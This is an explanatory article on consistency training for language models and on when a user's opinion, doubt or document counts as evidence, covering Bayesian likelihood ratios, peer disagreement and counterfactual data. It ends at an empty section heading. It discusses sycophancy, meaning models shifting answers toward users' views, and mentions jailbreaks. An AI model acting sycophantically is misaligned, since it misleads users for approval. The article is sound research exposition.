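# Which prompt cues a language model should be trained to ignore

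## What consistency training asks of a model

Consistency training is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model to respond the same way to two prompts that differ only in some added text. Researchers use it mainly against sycophancy, where a model shifts its answers toward a user's opinion, and against jailbreaks, where role-play or other framing gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The training needs no answer key because the model's own response to the plain prompt is the target for the prompt with the added text. A person must still decide which additions the model should ignore.

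That decision is easy for some additions and hard for others. For example, a multiple-choice question might ask which of these metals has the highest melting point: (A) iron, (B) titanium, (C) tungsten or (D) platinum. The answer is C. A user can put this question to a model in at least four ways.

| Version | What the user adds to the question |
|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing |
| Opinion | "I think it's B." |
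| Doubt | "Are you sure?", sent after the model has answered C |
| Document | A handbook page with the melting points: iron 1,538 °C, titanium 1,668 °C, tungsten 3,422 °C, platinum 1,768 °C |

The opinion and the doubt give information only about the user, whereas the handbook page answers the question about metals. Switching from C to B after the opinion is therefore a mistake, but switching from B to C after reading the page is correct.

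A cue is text in a prompt that points towards one answer, whether or not it gives a good reason for it. "Are you sure?" is a borderline case, since it names no option and only casts doubt on the answer the model has just given. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, use the word more narrowly, for text that points to an option without valid evidence. The wider sense is more useful here, because applying the narrow one requires someone to have already sorted the good reasons from the bad. The clean prompt is the question without the cue, and the cued prompt (some papers call it "wrapped") is the question with it.

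Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give a user's view more weight than it deserves. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly defines it as fitting answers to what the user believes, or seems to believe, "often at the expense of truthfulness". Users are sometimes right, so agreement alone is not sycophancy, and recent test sets reflect this. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), some prompts include "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, while others give the correct option after the same words. In other versions, a professor of the subject insists on an answer, or the user admits to getting such questions wrong almost every time.

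### Training one prompt at a time, and training on pairs

Developers have three common ways of changing how a model responds. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses. SFT maximizes the sum of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the collected examples, where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training raises the expected score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

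In their usual form, all three treat each prompt separately. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why sycophancy persists. Each response may look coherent in its own conversation, and the fault shows only when someone compares the model's answers to prompts with and without the user's opinion. They propose putting this comparison into the training objective.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a general formula for this, which covers any two variations of a prompt. For cues, one variation is the clean prompt $x$ and the other is the cued prompt $\tilde{x}$:

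$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\Big[\, d\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\; f_{\theta_0}(x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $f$ is whatever the developer wants to keep the same, such as the output text or some internal state, and $d$ measures how far apart the two sides are. $\theta_0$ are the model's parameters before training. Training changes only the response to the cued prompt, and the clean side stays fixed as a reference. If both sides could change, a model that answered A to every question would be perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues warn of such trivial solutions and recommend combining a consistency objective with an ordinary one that rewards useful answers.

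Four methods use different choices of $f$ and $d$. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which matches output tokens. The model answers the clean prompt, and SFT then trains it to produce the same answer, including the reasoning, when it sees the cued prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT), from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), matches activations in the residual stream, the running internal state that each layer reads and adds to. It matches them only over the tokens that the two prompts share at their end. Training became unstable when Irpan and colleagues tried to match activations at every token position.

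*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes attention consistency training (AttCT), which matches attention patterns, meaning how much weight each attention head gives to each earlier token. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), which uses reinforcement learning to match only how often an outcome occurs. Suppose the model picks the cued option in 40% of its samples with the cue and in 5% without it. The reward is then $-(0.40-0.05)(1-0.40) = -0.21$ for a sample that picks the cued option and $+0.14$ for a sample that picks anything else. The reward does not depend on the rest of the response, including any mention of the cue.

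Newer variants keep the same objective but generate the training data differently. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), the model answers the cued prompt during training, and a frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt scores that answer token by token. One pair of prompts is a question about inflation and savings, with and without the words "THE ANSWER IS C." Across three model families, models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after SFT on fixed clean-prompt answers and 8.1% after the on-policy version. The on-policy version did better than ordinary BCT, but these cues, too, named only wrong answers.

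### Why the choice of pairs carries the judgement

The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula, and neither does the quality of the cue. Consider a model that ignores the cue entirely and computes from $\tilde{x}$ exactly what the starting model computed from $x$. Every distance is then zero, and no model can score better. For BCT the same result comes from splitting the expected loss on a pair into two parts, with the target $y$ drawn from the starting model:

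$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\big] = H\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first part is the entropy, or spread, of the starting model's clean answers, which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the model answers the cued prompt with the same probabilities as the clean one. In RMCT, a model that ignores the cue names the cued option equally often with and without it, so the rewards are zero. Gupta and colleagues state that ignoring the cue minimizes the objectives of all four methods. They therefore expected correct cues to lose some influence as well, and found that they did.

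A model can reach the minimum loss by ignoring every cue. It can also do so by ignoring "I think it's B" only in the wordings it met during training and reading everything else carefully. Both models have the same loss on the training pairs, so experiments are needed to determine which one a training run produces.

In the melting-point example, a developer who pairs the clean question with the opinion trains the model to disregard the opinion, and the same loss would train it to disregard the handbook page if the developer paired the clean question with that instead. Training a model to ignore an opinion can also reinforce a wrong answer, because "consistency is not the same as correctness", as Africa and Mani put it. If the starting model wrongly answers B to the clean question in 70% of samples and a user writes "I think it's C", then 70% of BCT's targets are still B, and the model learns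 to keep its wrong answer despite a correct hint.

Pres and colleagues write a consistency requirement as an implication: if two inputs stand in relation $R$, the outputs must stand in relation $S$. Choosing these relations requires judgement. For sycophancy, $R$ holds when two prompts are equivalent in meaning but differ in the preference the user reveals, and $S$ holds when the answers are equivalent. The framework also allows relations under which a change in the input must change the answer in a particular way, which is closer to what the handbook page calls for. Pres and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only moves the difficulty into specifying the relations. They reply that judging whether two responses are consistent is much easier than writing the right response from scratch, and that language models can help with the judging.

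This is a good answer for paraphrases, since a competent reader can tell whether two wordings ask the same thing. It is weaker for user opinions. Classifying "I think it's B" as a difference in preference that leaves the meaning unchanged assumes that the user's belief is irrelevant to the answer. A judge can't establish that by comparing the two responses afterwards.

These methods descend from an older practice that had less of this problem. Irpan and colleagues trace consistency training to consistency regularization, in which researchers trained models to make the same prediction for an unlabelled example and an altered copy of it. In computer vision, the alteration might be a rotation, since a rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Even there, researchers had to choose alterations that suited the task, because rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9.

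### What the method achieved on Gemma and Gemini

Chua and colleagues gave the first evidence that the approach works on language models. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 prompts in which a user suggests an answer, mixed with the same amount of general instruction data. They then measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it, and on new tasks this fell from 23% to 3%. The trained model also changed 17% of its correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", down from 50%, although no training example contained that question. A control model trained on its own answers to prompts without cues still changed 39%. Training against one cue therefore made the model more resistant to others, which helps when those cues carry no useful information but could also lead the model to ignore cues it should use.

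Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then tested BCT and ACT on newer models, including four open-weight Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a frontier model at the time, with its reasoning mode off. They drew their training pairs from three existing question sets. In each cued prompt, the user states a preference for an incorrect answer. For example, the user says "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before a question about 2+2 in which option A is 5. Chua and colleagues had pointed their training cues at random options, some of them correct, because they wanted the model's reasoning to be uncorrelated with the cue, not opposed to it.

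Irpan and colleagues evaluated the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, both unmodified and with a wrong suggestion from the user. They compared consistency training with two alternatives. The DPO runs used the model's answer to the clean prompt as the preferred response and its answer to the cued prompt as the rejected one. The "stale" SFT runs used answers from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo as targets. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

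| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | DPO | Stale SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 81.4 |

On the Gemma models, both consistency methods gained roughly 10 to 15 points, and BCT did so without losing accuracy on the unmodified questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve. BCT gained about three points there but lowered accuracy by about one point. ACT gained 0.7 points, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence that it helped Gemini is weak. DPO did best on the smallest model but made Gemini markedly worse. Training on stale answers cut Gemini's accuracy on unmodified questions from 90.3% to 66.4%. On this evidence, a model's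 own fresh answers are better targets than an older model's.

Every suggestion in the evaluation was wrong, so a model that had learned to ignore all users' suggestions would have scored as well as one that judged each suggestion on its merits.

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model already behaves well on clean prompts; otherwise training can make bad behaviour consistent. They add that people still have to choose the clean prompts and the additions, and design filters that keep only the prompts the model handles well. They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. They checked for this by measuring how readily models answered harmless requests after jailbreak training, but say their checks were not exhaustive.

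The choice of additions matters a lot, as an example from Irpan and colleagues' blog post shows. They illustrate BCT with the cued prompt "A math expert usually answers 5. What is 2+2?" The model can safely ignore the expert because it needs no help with the sum. But if the same sentence comes before a problem that the model usually gets wrong, the expert's answer may be the best information in the prompt.

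A developer therefore has to make a series of decisions, each of which depends on the one before. They first set a standard for when a piece of text is a reason to change an answer. They can then list the cues that fail this standard and build prompt pairs that differ in those cues and in nothing else that matters. It makes sense to choose a training signal, whether one of the four methods or a different kind of reward, only after these steps. The tests come last, and they have to include cues that the model should follow.

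## When a cue counts as evidence

A cue is evidence if it is more likely to appear when one answer is true than when another is. The likelihood ratio measures its strength. For two candidate answers A and B, and a cue $c$ that favours B, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(c \mid \text{B is true})}{P(c \mid \text{A is true})}$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds of B against A after the cue are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Pressure, a cue that urges an answer without adding information about the question, has a ratio of 1 however forcefully the user words it.

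In the melting-point example, the handbook page has a very high ratio in favour of tungsten, because a handbook would hardly ever print those figures if titanium had the higher melting point. "I think it's B" can also be evidence if users tend to be right, but its ratio is harder to assess. It depends on how often people who write this about this kind of question are correct, which we can't tell from the sentence.

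### When a contradiction should change the answer

Suppose a question has only two options. The model gives A a probability of $p$ before it reads the cue, and a source then says B. Call the source's reliability $r$, the probability that its assertion on this kind of question is correct. The source says B with probability $r$ if B is true, and with probability $1-r$ if A is true. Bayes' rule then gives

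$$P(A \mid \text{source says B}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}$$

The model should switch to B when this falls below one half, which happens when $p(1-r) < (1-p)r$. Multiplying out gives $p - pr < r - pr$, which simplifies to $r > p$. A contradicting source should therefore reverse the answer only if the source's reliability, $r$, is higher than the model's confidence, $p$. The results below are for a model that gives its answer a probability of 0.8.

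| Source's reliability $r$ | Likelihood ratio for B | Probability of A afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | Keep A |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.63 | Keep A |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.31 | Switch to B |

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, use this rule to define the correct action in a benchmark, and show that preference training can teach a model an approximation of it. They work in log-odds, where $\mathrm{logit}(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$. A contradicting source subtracts $\mathrm{logit}(r)$ from $\mathrm{logit}(p)$, so a source with $r = 0.5$ subtracts zero. A source with $r < 0.5$ is evidence against whatever it asserts. Pierre-Simon Laplace made this point two centuries ago in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. Suppose an urn holds two numbers, and a witness who tells the truth four times in ten announces that number 1 was drawn. The announcement makes number 1 less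 probable.

The formula assumes that the source and the model make mistakes independently, but they often share them, since a popular misconception can mislead a user and also appear in the model's training text. With two options, shared mistakes change how far the probability moves but not the threshold. Let $b$ be the probability that both are right. When they disagree, the model is right with probability proportional to $p-b$ and the source with probability proportional to $r-b$, so the source is more likely to be right exactly when $r > p$.

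### Four options, and confidence that moves while the answer stays

On a two-option question, a source that is right half the time is worthless. On a four-option question it does much better than the 25% that guessing would achieve, so its statements carry information. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and spreads the rest evenly, with about 0.133 each for B, C and D. A source with $r = 0.5$, whose mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, says B. It would say B with probability 1/2 if B were true and 1/6 if any other option were true, which is a ratio of 3. The probability of A becomes

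$$\frac{0.6 \times \tfrac16}{0.6 \times \tfrac16 + 0.133 \times \tfrac12 + 2 \times 0.133 \times \tfrac16} = \frac{0.100}{0.211} \approx 0.47$$

B rises to 0.32, and A is still the best answer. The model should keep A and be less sure of it.

The threshold $r > p$ applies here only because the model and the source both spread their remaining probability evenly. If B was already the model's second choice, with 0.3 against 0.05 each for C and D, the same remark from the same source raises B to 0.56 and lowers A to 0.38. The model should then switch, although $r$ is below $p$. A hint therefore deserves more attention when it names the model's second choice than when it names an option the model had nearly ruled out.

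Training a model to keep its answer unchanged is different from training it to keep its probabilities unchanged. If the probability of A falls from 0.60 to 0.47 and A is still the model's choice, a test that records only the chosen letter shows no effect. A consistency loss on the model's probabilities is lowest when the probability of A stays at 0.60, so it penalizes the shift even though the evidence supports it.

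### When the source is as good as the model

In the closely related problem of peer disagreement, philosophers ask what you should believe when someone with the same evidence and equal ability reaches the opposite conclusion. Setting $r = p$ in the two-option formula gives 0.5 for every value of $p$. Elga (2006) defends this answer as the "equal weight view" in *Reflection and Disagreement*. He holds that the probability you give to being right after a disagreement should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being right if such a disagreement arose. The view also covers advisers of unequal ability, so a better adviser should move you past the halfway point and a worse one should leave you short of it.

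Elga argues for it with a long series of horse races that you and a friend judge by eye, without ever learning the official results. If you could reasonably be 70% confident of your own verdict in every disagreement, then after many races you could conclude that you were the better judge, even though you had learned only that the two of you disagreed. Elga calls this bootstrapping and considers it absurd. A developer who estimated users' reliability from how often they agreed with the model would make the same mistake, because the developer would be using the model's own answers as evidence that it deserves more trust than its users.

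Some answers are too absurd to deserve equal weight. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one gets \$28 each while the other gets \$280, the first should not drop to 50% confidence in her own answer. Elga agrees, because before doing the sum she would already have expected that, if her friend's answer looked insane, her friend had made the mistake. Reliability therefore has to be judged for the specific claim and conditions. A user who is generally careful may still have made a typing error in a particular message.

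Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view. He imagines two people with the same evidence, one of whom gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The equal weight view would move both to 0.5, whatever the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 0.2, Kelly thinks the person who read it correctly should not have to move as far as the person who misread it. His alternative, the Total Evidence View, counts the original evidence alongside the two opinions. He accepts splitting the difference when two equally good thermometers disagree, because their readings are all the evidence anyone has. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, adds that believers in equal weight must lower their confidence in it, because capable philosophers reject it. This objection is serious for a universal principle of rationality,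 but less serious for a rule about weighing a user's answer on metals.

Kelly's objection matters in practice for models because they can usually look at the question again. If a user writes "it's B, because" and gives a reason, the model can check the reason. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, says that a listener has direct justification when she can see for herself that an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion, and only indirect justification when she can't follow the argument and infers from the way an expert argues that the expert probably knows the subject. Once a model has verified a correction, it hardly matters who sent it. The comparison of $r$ with $p$ applies to bare assertions and to arguments that the model can't check.

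### What bare doubt is worth

A user who asks "Are you sure?" doesn't suggest a different answer, so the likelihood ratio comes from comparing how often users ask this after wrong answers and after right ones. If users question 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 against the answer. A model that gave its answer a probability of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) should then lower it to about 0.67 (odds of 2 to 1).

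The model should keep its answer here too. To justify a switch on a two-option question, users would need to question wrong answers more than 4 times as often as right ones. With four options and the remaining 0.2 probability spread evenly, each rival has only 0.067, so the ratio would have to exceed 12. A user's doubt alone is rarely strong enough evidence for a switch. It is a good reason to recheck the work, and the model should base any change of answer on what it finds.

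If a benchmark's designers challenge every answer, they challenge right and wrong ones equally often, so the ratio is 1. Some tests send follow-up challenges only after correct answers, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) do in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* In such a test, a challenge is a sign that the answer was right. A model trained on conversations like these could learn that doubt never matters, which would be true in the training data but not with users who tend to speak up when something looks wrong.

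### Titles, majorities and repetition

A claimed title should affect the model only through the person's reliability, $r$. Suppose that on some type of two-option question metallurgists are right 95% of the time and other people 50%, and that half of those who say they are metallurgists really are. The reliability of someone who claims the title is then $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.725$. If that person disagrees with the model, a model with 0.8 confidence in its answer should keep it and lower its confidence to 0.60, while a model with 0.7 confidence should switch, so ignoring titles and deferring to experts are both wrong as general policies.

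Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement by other experts, since an institution certifies people after checking that they know the field's methods and basic facts. When a user types a title into a chat, the model usually has no sign that any institution made that check. Goldman lists four other things a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, the agreement of further experts, their interests and biases, and their track records. A track record bears most directly on $r$. Yang and Yeung set it against prestige in one set of test items, where the model should keep its answer when a senior expert with 50% audited accuracy disagrees, but follow an anonymous commenter with 90% audited accuracy.

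Several sources can justify a change that one can't. If the sources are independent, their ratios multiply. When a model gives its answer a probability of 0.8, one disagreeing source of reliability 0.7 lowers that to 0.63, two lower it to 0.42 and three to 0.24. Laplace gives another example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. One witness tells the truth nine times in ten and another seven times in ten, and both report that number 2 was drawn from an urn. If the urn holds only two numbers, the probability that they are right is 21/22. It rises to 2079/2080 if the urn holds a hundred, because two witnesses who are both wrong would then rarely name the same number. Laplace assumes that the witnesses have no secret agreement.

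The calculation fails without independence. If three users all read the same web page, their statements count as one source and the answer should stay at 0.63. Moving to 0.24 would count the page three times. Goldman's examples are a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and a rumour heard from four people who all accepted it uncritically. The general method is to ask how likely the second statement was given the first. A follower who repeats everything would have repeated this claim whether it was true or false, so the ratio is 1.

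People who rely on others can still add evidence. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general. The likelihood ratio shows one way it can fail. Someone who passes on some rumours and drops others adds evidence if the ones they pass on are more often true.

When a single user repeats "I think it's B", the second message adds almost no evidence, because someone who believed this a minute ago will probably still believe it whether or not it is true. It adds a little more if the user has looked the matter up in the meantime, or has read the model's explanation and still disagrees, since some mistaken users would have changed their minds by then. A claim that "90% of people choose B" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model has only one user's report of what people choose, and that report is only as reliable as the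 user.

### Separating information from approval

A user's opinion can change a model's answer because the opinion is informative or because agreement pleases the user. The social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard (1955) named these two effects in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is influence to conform to another's positive expectations, which are those that earn goodwill when met. Deutsch and Gerard note that the two usually occur together.

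Their experiment shows how to separate the two. Students at New York University judged which of three lines matched a given line, after other participants had apparently given their answers. On 12 of the 18 trials in each of two series, the others all gave the same wrong answer. Students made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group when they sat face to face with these people, who were working for the experimenters, and 5.92 when they sat behind partitions and pressed buttons. A third set of students, also behind partitions, made an average of 12.47 such errors after hearing that they belonged to a group and that the five most accurate of twenty groups would win theatre tickets.

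The lights on the panels showed the same answers with and without the prize, so information doesn't easily explain why errors doubled. Seven of the fifteen students in the prize condition mentioned feeling obliged to the others. Some of the remaining 5.92 errors probably came from treating the others' answers as information, since people who judge such lines alone make less than one error on average. Deutsch and Gerard admit that some students had not realized they were anonymous, so a desire for approval may have caused some of those errors too. Students also followed the group more when they judged the lines from memory, which fits the rule above because a less certain judge has a lower $p$.

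*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) makes a comparable separation for language models. It starts from the position that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence. The model estimates the probability of an outcome given a piece of evidence, such as how a negotiation will end or whether people in a given country would accept some behaviour. In the "abstract" condition, the prompt contains no opinions. In the third-party condition, a person with a common first name believes that the outcome will occur. In the user condition, "I believe" replaces "[name] believes". The difference between the last two conditions measures sycophancy, assuming that the named person and the user are equally well informed.

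The table gives the change in log-odds when models stated a single probability. If the logarithms are natural, a change of 0.35 multiplies the odds by about 1.4.

| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Further effect when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
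| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

With the control, GPT-4o mini ranks as less sycophantic than Phi-4, because the extra weight it gave to the user was less than half of Phi-4's. An ordinary test would rank them the other way, since GPT-4o mini moved by 0.40 from the abstract condition to the user condition and Phi-4 moved by 0.29. Most of GPT-4o mini's movement was a response to an opinion, regardless of whose it was. The assumption of equal knowledge is reasonable for these tasks, where neither person took part in the negotiation, but it would be a poor one if a user were asking about their own job or symptoms.

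As a second measure, Atwell and colleagues compare each stated probability with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's other estimates. Those estimates are the probability of the outcome before the evidence, and the probability of the evidence if the outcome does and does not occur. The user's opinion generally increased the error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence. When a model had underreacted, the opinion usually reduced the error by pushing the model in the right direction, though for the wrong reason. For Mistral 7B, the error rose by 0.08 in cases of overreaction and fell by 0.36 in cases of underreaction.

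This second measure does not fully implement weighting an opinion by its reliability. The Bayesian reference value accounts for the scenario or the country but not the user's opinion, so a model that justifiably gives some weight to an informed user's opinion moves away from that value. A complete version would also include how likely the user was to voice this opinion if the outcome were going to occur, and how likely if it were not.

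A training result from the same paper shows why the third-party condition is worth keeping. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to give the same probability in all three conditions, which is effectively consistency training. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model came to treat users and third parties much more alike, partly by giving third parties' opinions more weight.

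### Strict independence and judging by results

A simpler standard is that the cue should make no difference to the answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define independence this way in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, as $P(Y \mid X, B) = P(Y \mid X)$ for prompt $X$, cue $B$ and answer $Y$. They concede that an optimal model may rationally use a cue that predicts correctness even weakly. Their definition agrees with the likelihood standard only when the ratio is 1.

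How much accuracy a model loses under strict independence depends on who is talking to it. Suppose that on a set of two-option questions, the model is right with probability $p$ and the source with probability $r$. A model that ignores the source is right with probability $p$, while one that follows the threshold rule is right with probability $\max(p, r)$. If the model is more accurate than its users, ignoring them doesn't reduce its accuracy, although its confidence will be somewhat off. This supports strict independence on general-knowledge questions, where strong models now outperform most users. The argument fails for what users know best, such as the contents of their own files or what happened at work this morning.

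A change of answer can be judged by the support available when the model answers or by whether the new answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues use the first standard, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported guess can turn out to be right. Suppose a model is right on 80% of 1,000 two-option questions and an independent source is right on 90% of them.

| | Source contradicts the model | What following the source does |
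|---|---|---|
| Model was right (800 questions) | 80 | Turns 80 right answers wrong |
| Model was wrong (200 questions) | 180 | Turns 180 wrong answers right |

Following the source is the correct policy and raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. But a test made up only of the 80 cases in the first row would score the model as following a wrong cue every time. Judging single answers by hindsight therefore penalizes sound reasoning. Developers still need results over the whole set to find out whether the source is right 90% of the time.

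### Where the standard runs out

Everything above treats $r$ as known. For a single claim, an average is enough. If a user is equally likely to be a guesser at 0.5 or an expert at 0.9, the claim should count as coming from a source at 0.7. But someone has to estimate that average, and Elga offers no method for rating an adviser, calling the question "a huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter". The average also depends on the population of users. In real use, "I think it's B" might come from someone who is right 70% of the time, while in a training set it might come from a fictional user who is always wrong. A developer has to decide which of these the model should expect. The user's own account of their reliability doesn't settle this, since it is one more claim. Yang and Yeung found that their trained model followed a source's self-reported figure even when an audit contradicted it.

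The model's own $p$ can also be wrong if the model is poorly calibrated. Suppose it is right on only 60% of the questions where it reports 80% confidence. If a source with reliability 0.7 contradicts its answer, updating from 0.8 gives a probability of 0.63 that the answer is right, so the model keeps it. Updating from the true 0.6 gives 0.39, so the model should have switched. An overconfident model would therefore keep some answers it should change, even if it applied the rule perfectly.

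Atwell and colleagues tested a two-step correction that adjusts each model's initial probabilities to match the frequency of correct answers, then multiplies the odds after the evidence by the same factor. In the example, this takes 0.63 to 0.39. Across their models, the two steps together reduced the departure from Bayes' rule. Correcting only the initial probabilities increased it, because the corrected initial probabilities were then compared with uncorrected later ones. Before correction, the models' stated probabilities typically missed the Bayesian value by between 0.20 and 0.45, even without anyone's opinion in the prompt. The rule's result can depend on a gap of 0.1 between $r$ and $p$, which is well below the size of these errors.

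The likelihood ratio is hard to apply to questions of taste because it requires an answer that is true or false regardless of what the user wants. If a user asks which of the four metals would make the nicest ring and adds "I love the look of platinum", removing the preference would change the question. Pres and colleagues' consistency requirement therefore does not apply, and the model should take the preference into account. It should still ignore the preference when it says which metal is hardest to scratch.

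Moral questions are more contested. Atwell and colleagues include these questions because their measures need no answer key, but the measures only test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. They can't determine how much a user's moral opinion should count, because that depends on whether the question has a correct answer and whether the user is good at finding it. A developer who trains a model to ignore or follow such opinions takes a position on both of these issues.

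## Tests of irrelevance from counterfactual data and invariant learning

Years before anyone trained chatbots to resist sycophancy, researchers who trained text classifiers had to decide which cues a model should ignore. Their models learned spurious correlations, which are patterns that help on the training data but that a model should not rely on. For example, a sentiment classifier may treat the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review because horror films had worse reviews in its training set. A user's stated answer could be another such pattern. The tools these researchers built can help a developer check whether it is, but each one requires a person to make part of the judgement.

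### Editing a text until the right answer changes

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews. Workers had to make negative reviews positive and positive reviews negative, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker turned a "worst ever" scene into a "wildest ever" one and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The original and the rewrite form a counterfactual pair, meaning two texts that differ only in one chosen feature, here the reviewer's opinion. Adding such rewrites to the training data is called counterfactual data augmentation.

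Counterfactual data works because editors leave irrelevant words alone. If an editor makes a negative review of a horror film positive, "horror" appears in both versions, once with each label, so it no longer predicts the label. The table shows the percentage of reviews that a Bi-LSTM (an older kind of neural network) and BERT (a pretrained language model) classified correctly after training on equal amounts of data.

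| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original reviews | Bi-LSTM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

BERT also improved on texts from elsewhere, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts.

A developer could do the same with a user's stated answer. Suppose the melting-point question is followed by "I think it's B", where B is titanium. Changing "highest melting point" to "lowest density" makes titanium the correct answer and leaves the user's sentence unchanged. The user is wrong in one version and right in the other, so a model trained on both learns to give the sentence no weight. The developer wants this if users are guessing. But the model would learn the same thing even if real users were right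 90% of the time, because the pairing makes the likelihood ratio 1 in the training data, whatever it is in real use.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analysed a simple linear model and showed that if editors never change a useful feature, the model can't distinguish it from a spurious one. When the edits cover too few of the useful features, the model can do worse than one trained without edited data. Their example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. If editors always create contradictions by changing "eating" to "drinking", the model learns to rely on the verbs and misses a change from "two children" to "three children".

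They confirmed this with RoBERTa, another pretrained language model. After training on pairs in which editors had only inserted words, it was right on 79.3% of new insertions but only 67.8% of word replacements. Training on the same number of ordinary examples gave 74.9% and 75.2%. Editors also relied on easy tricks, such as adding "not" to create a contradiction. On a test where "not" did not indicate a contradiction, models trained on the edited data scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for those trained on ordinary data.

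*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reached a similar conclusion. More variety in the edits seems to help. With the number of examples fixed, Joshi and He got better results on new kinds of text as they added more types of edit. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, had a language model make looser, larger rewrites, and in some settings these worked better than edits by hand. It is therefore risky to train a model to ignore cues using only pairs that change the question. Unless other pairs change the reasons or documents a user adds, the model could learn that nothing a user adds ever matters.

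### Tests that expect no change and tests that expect one

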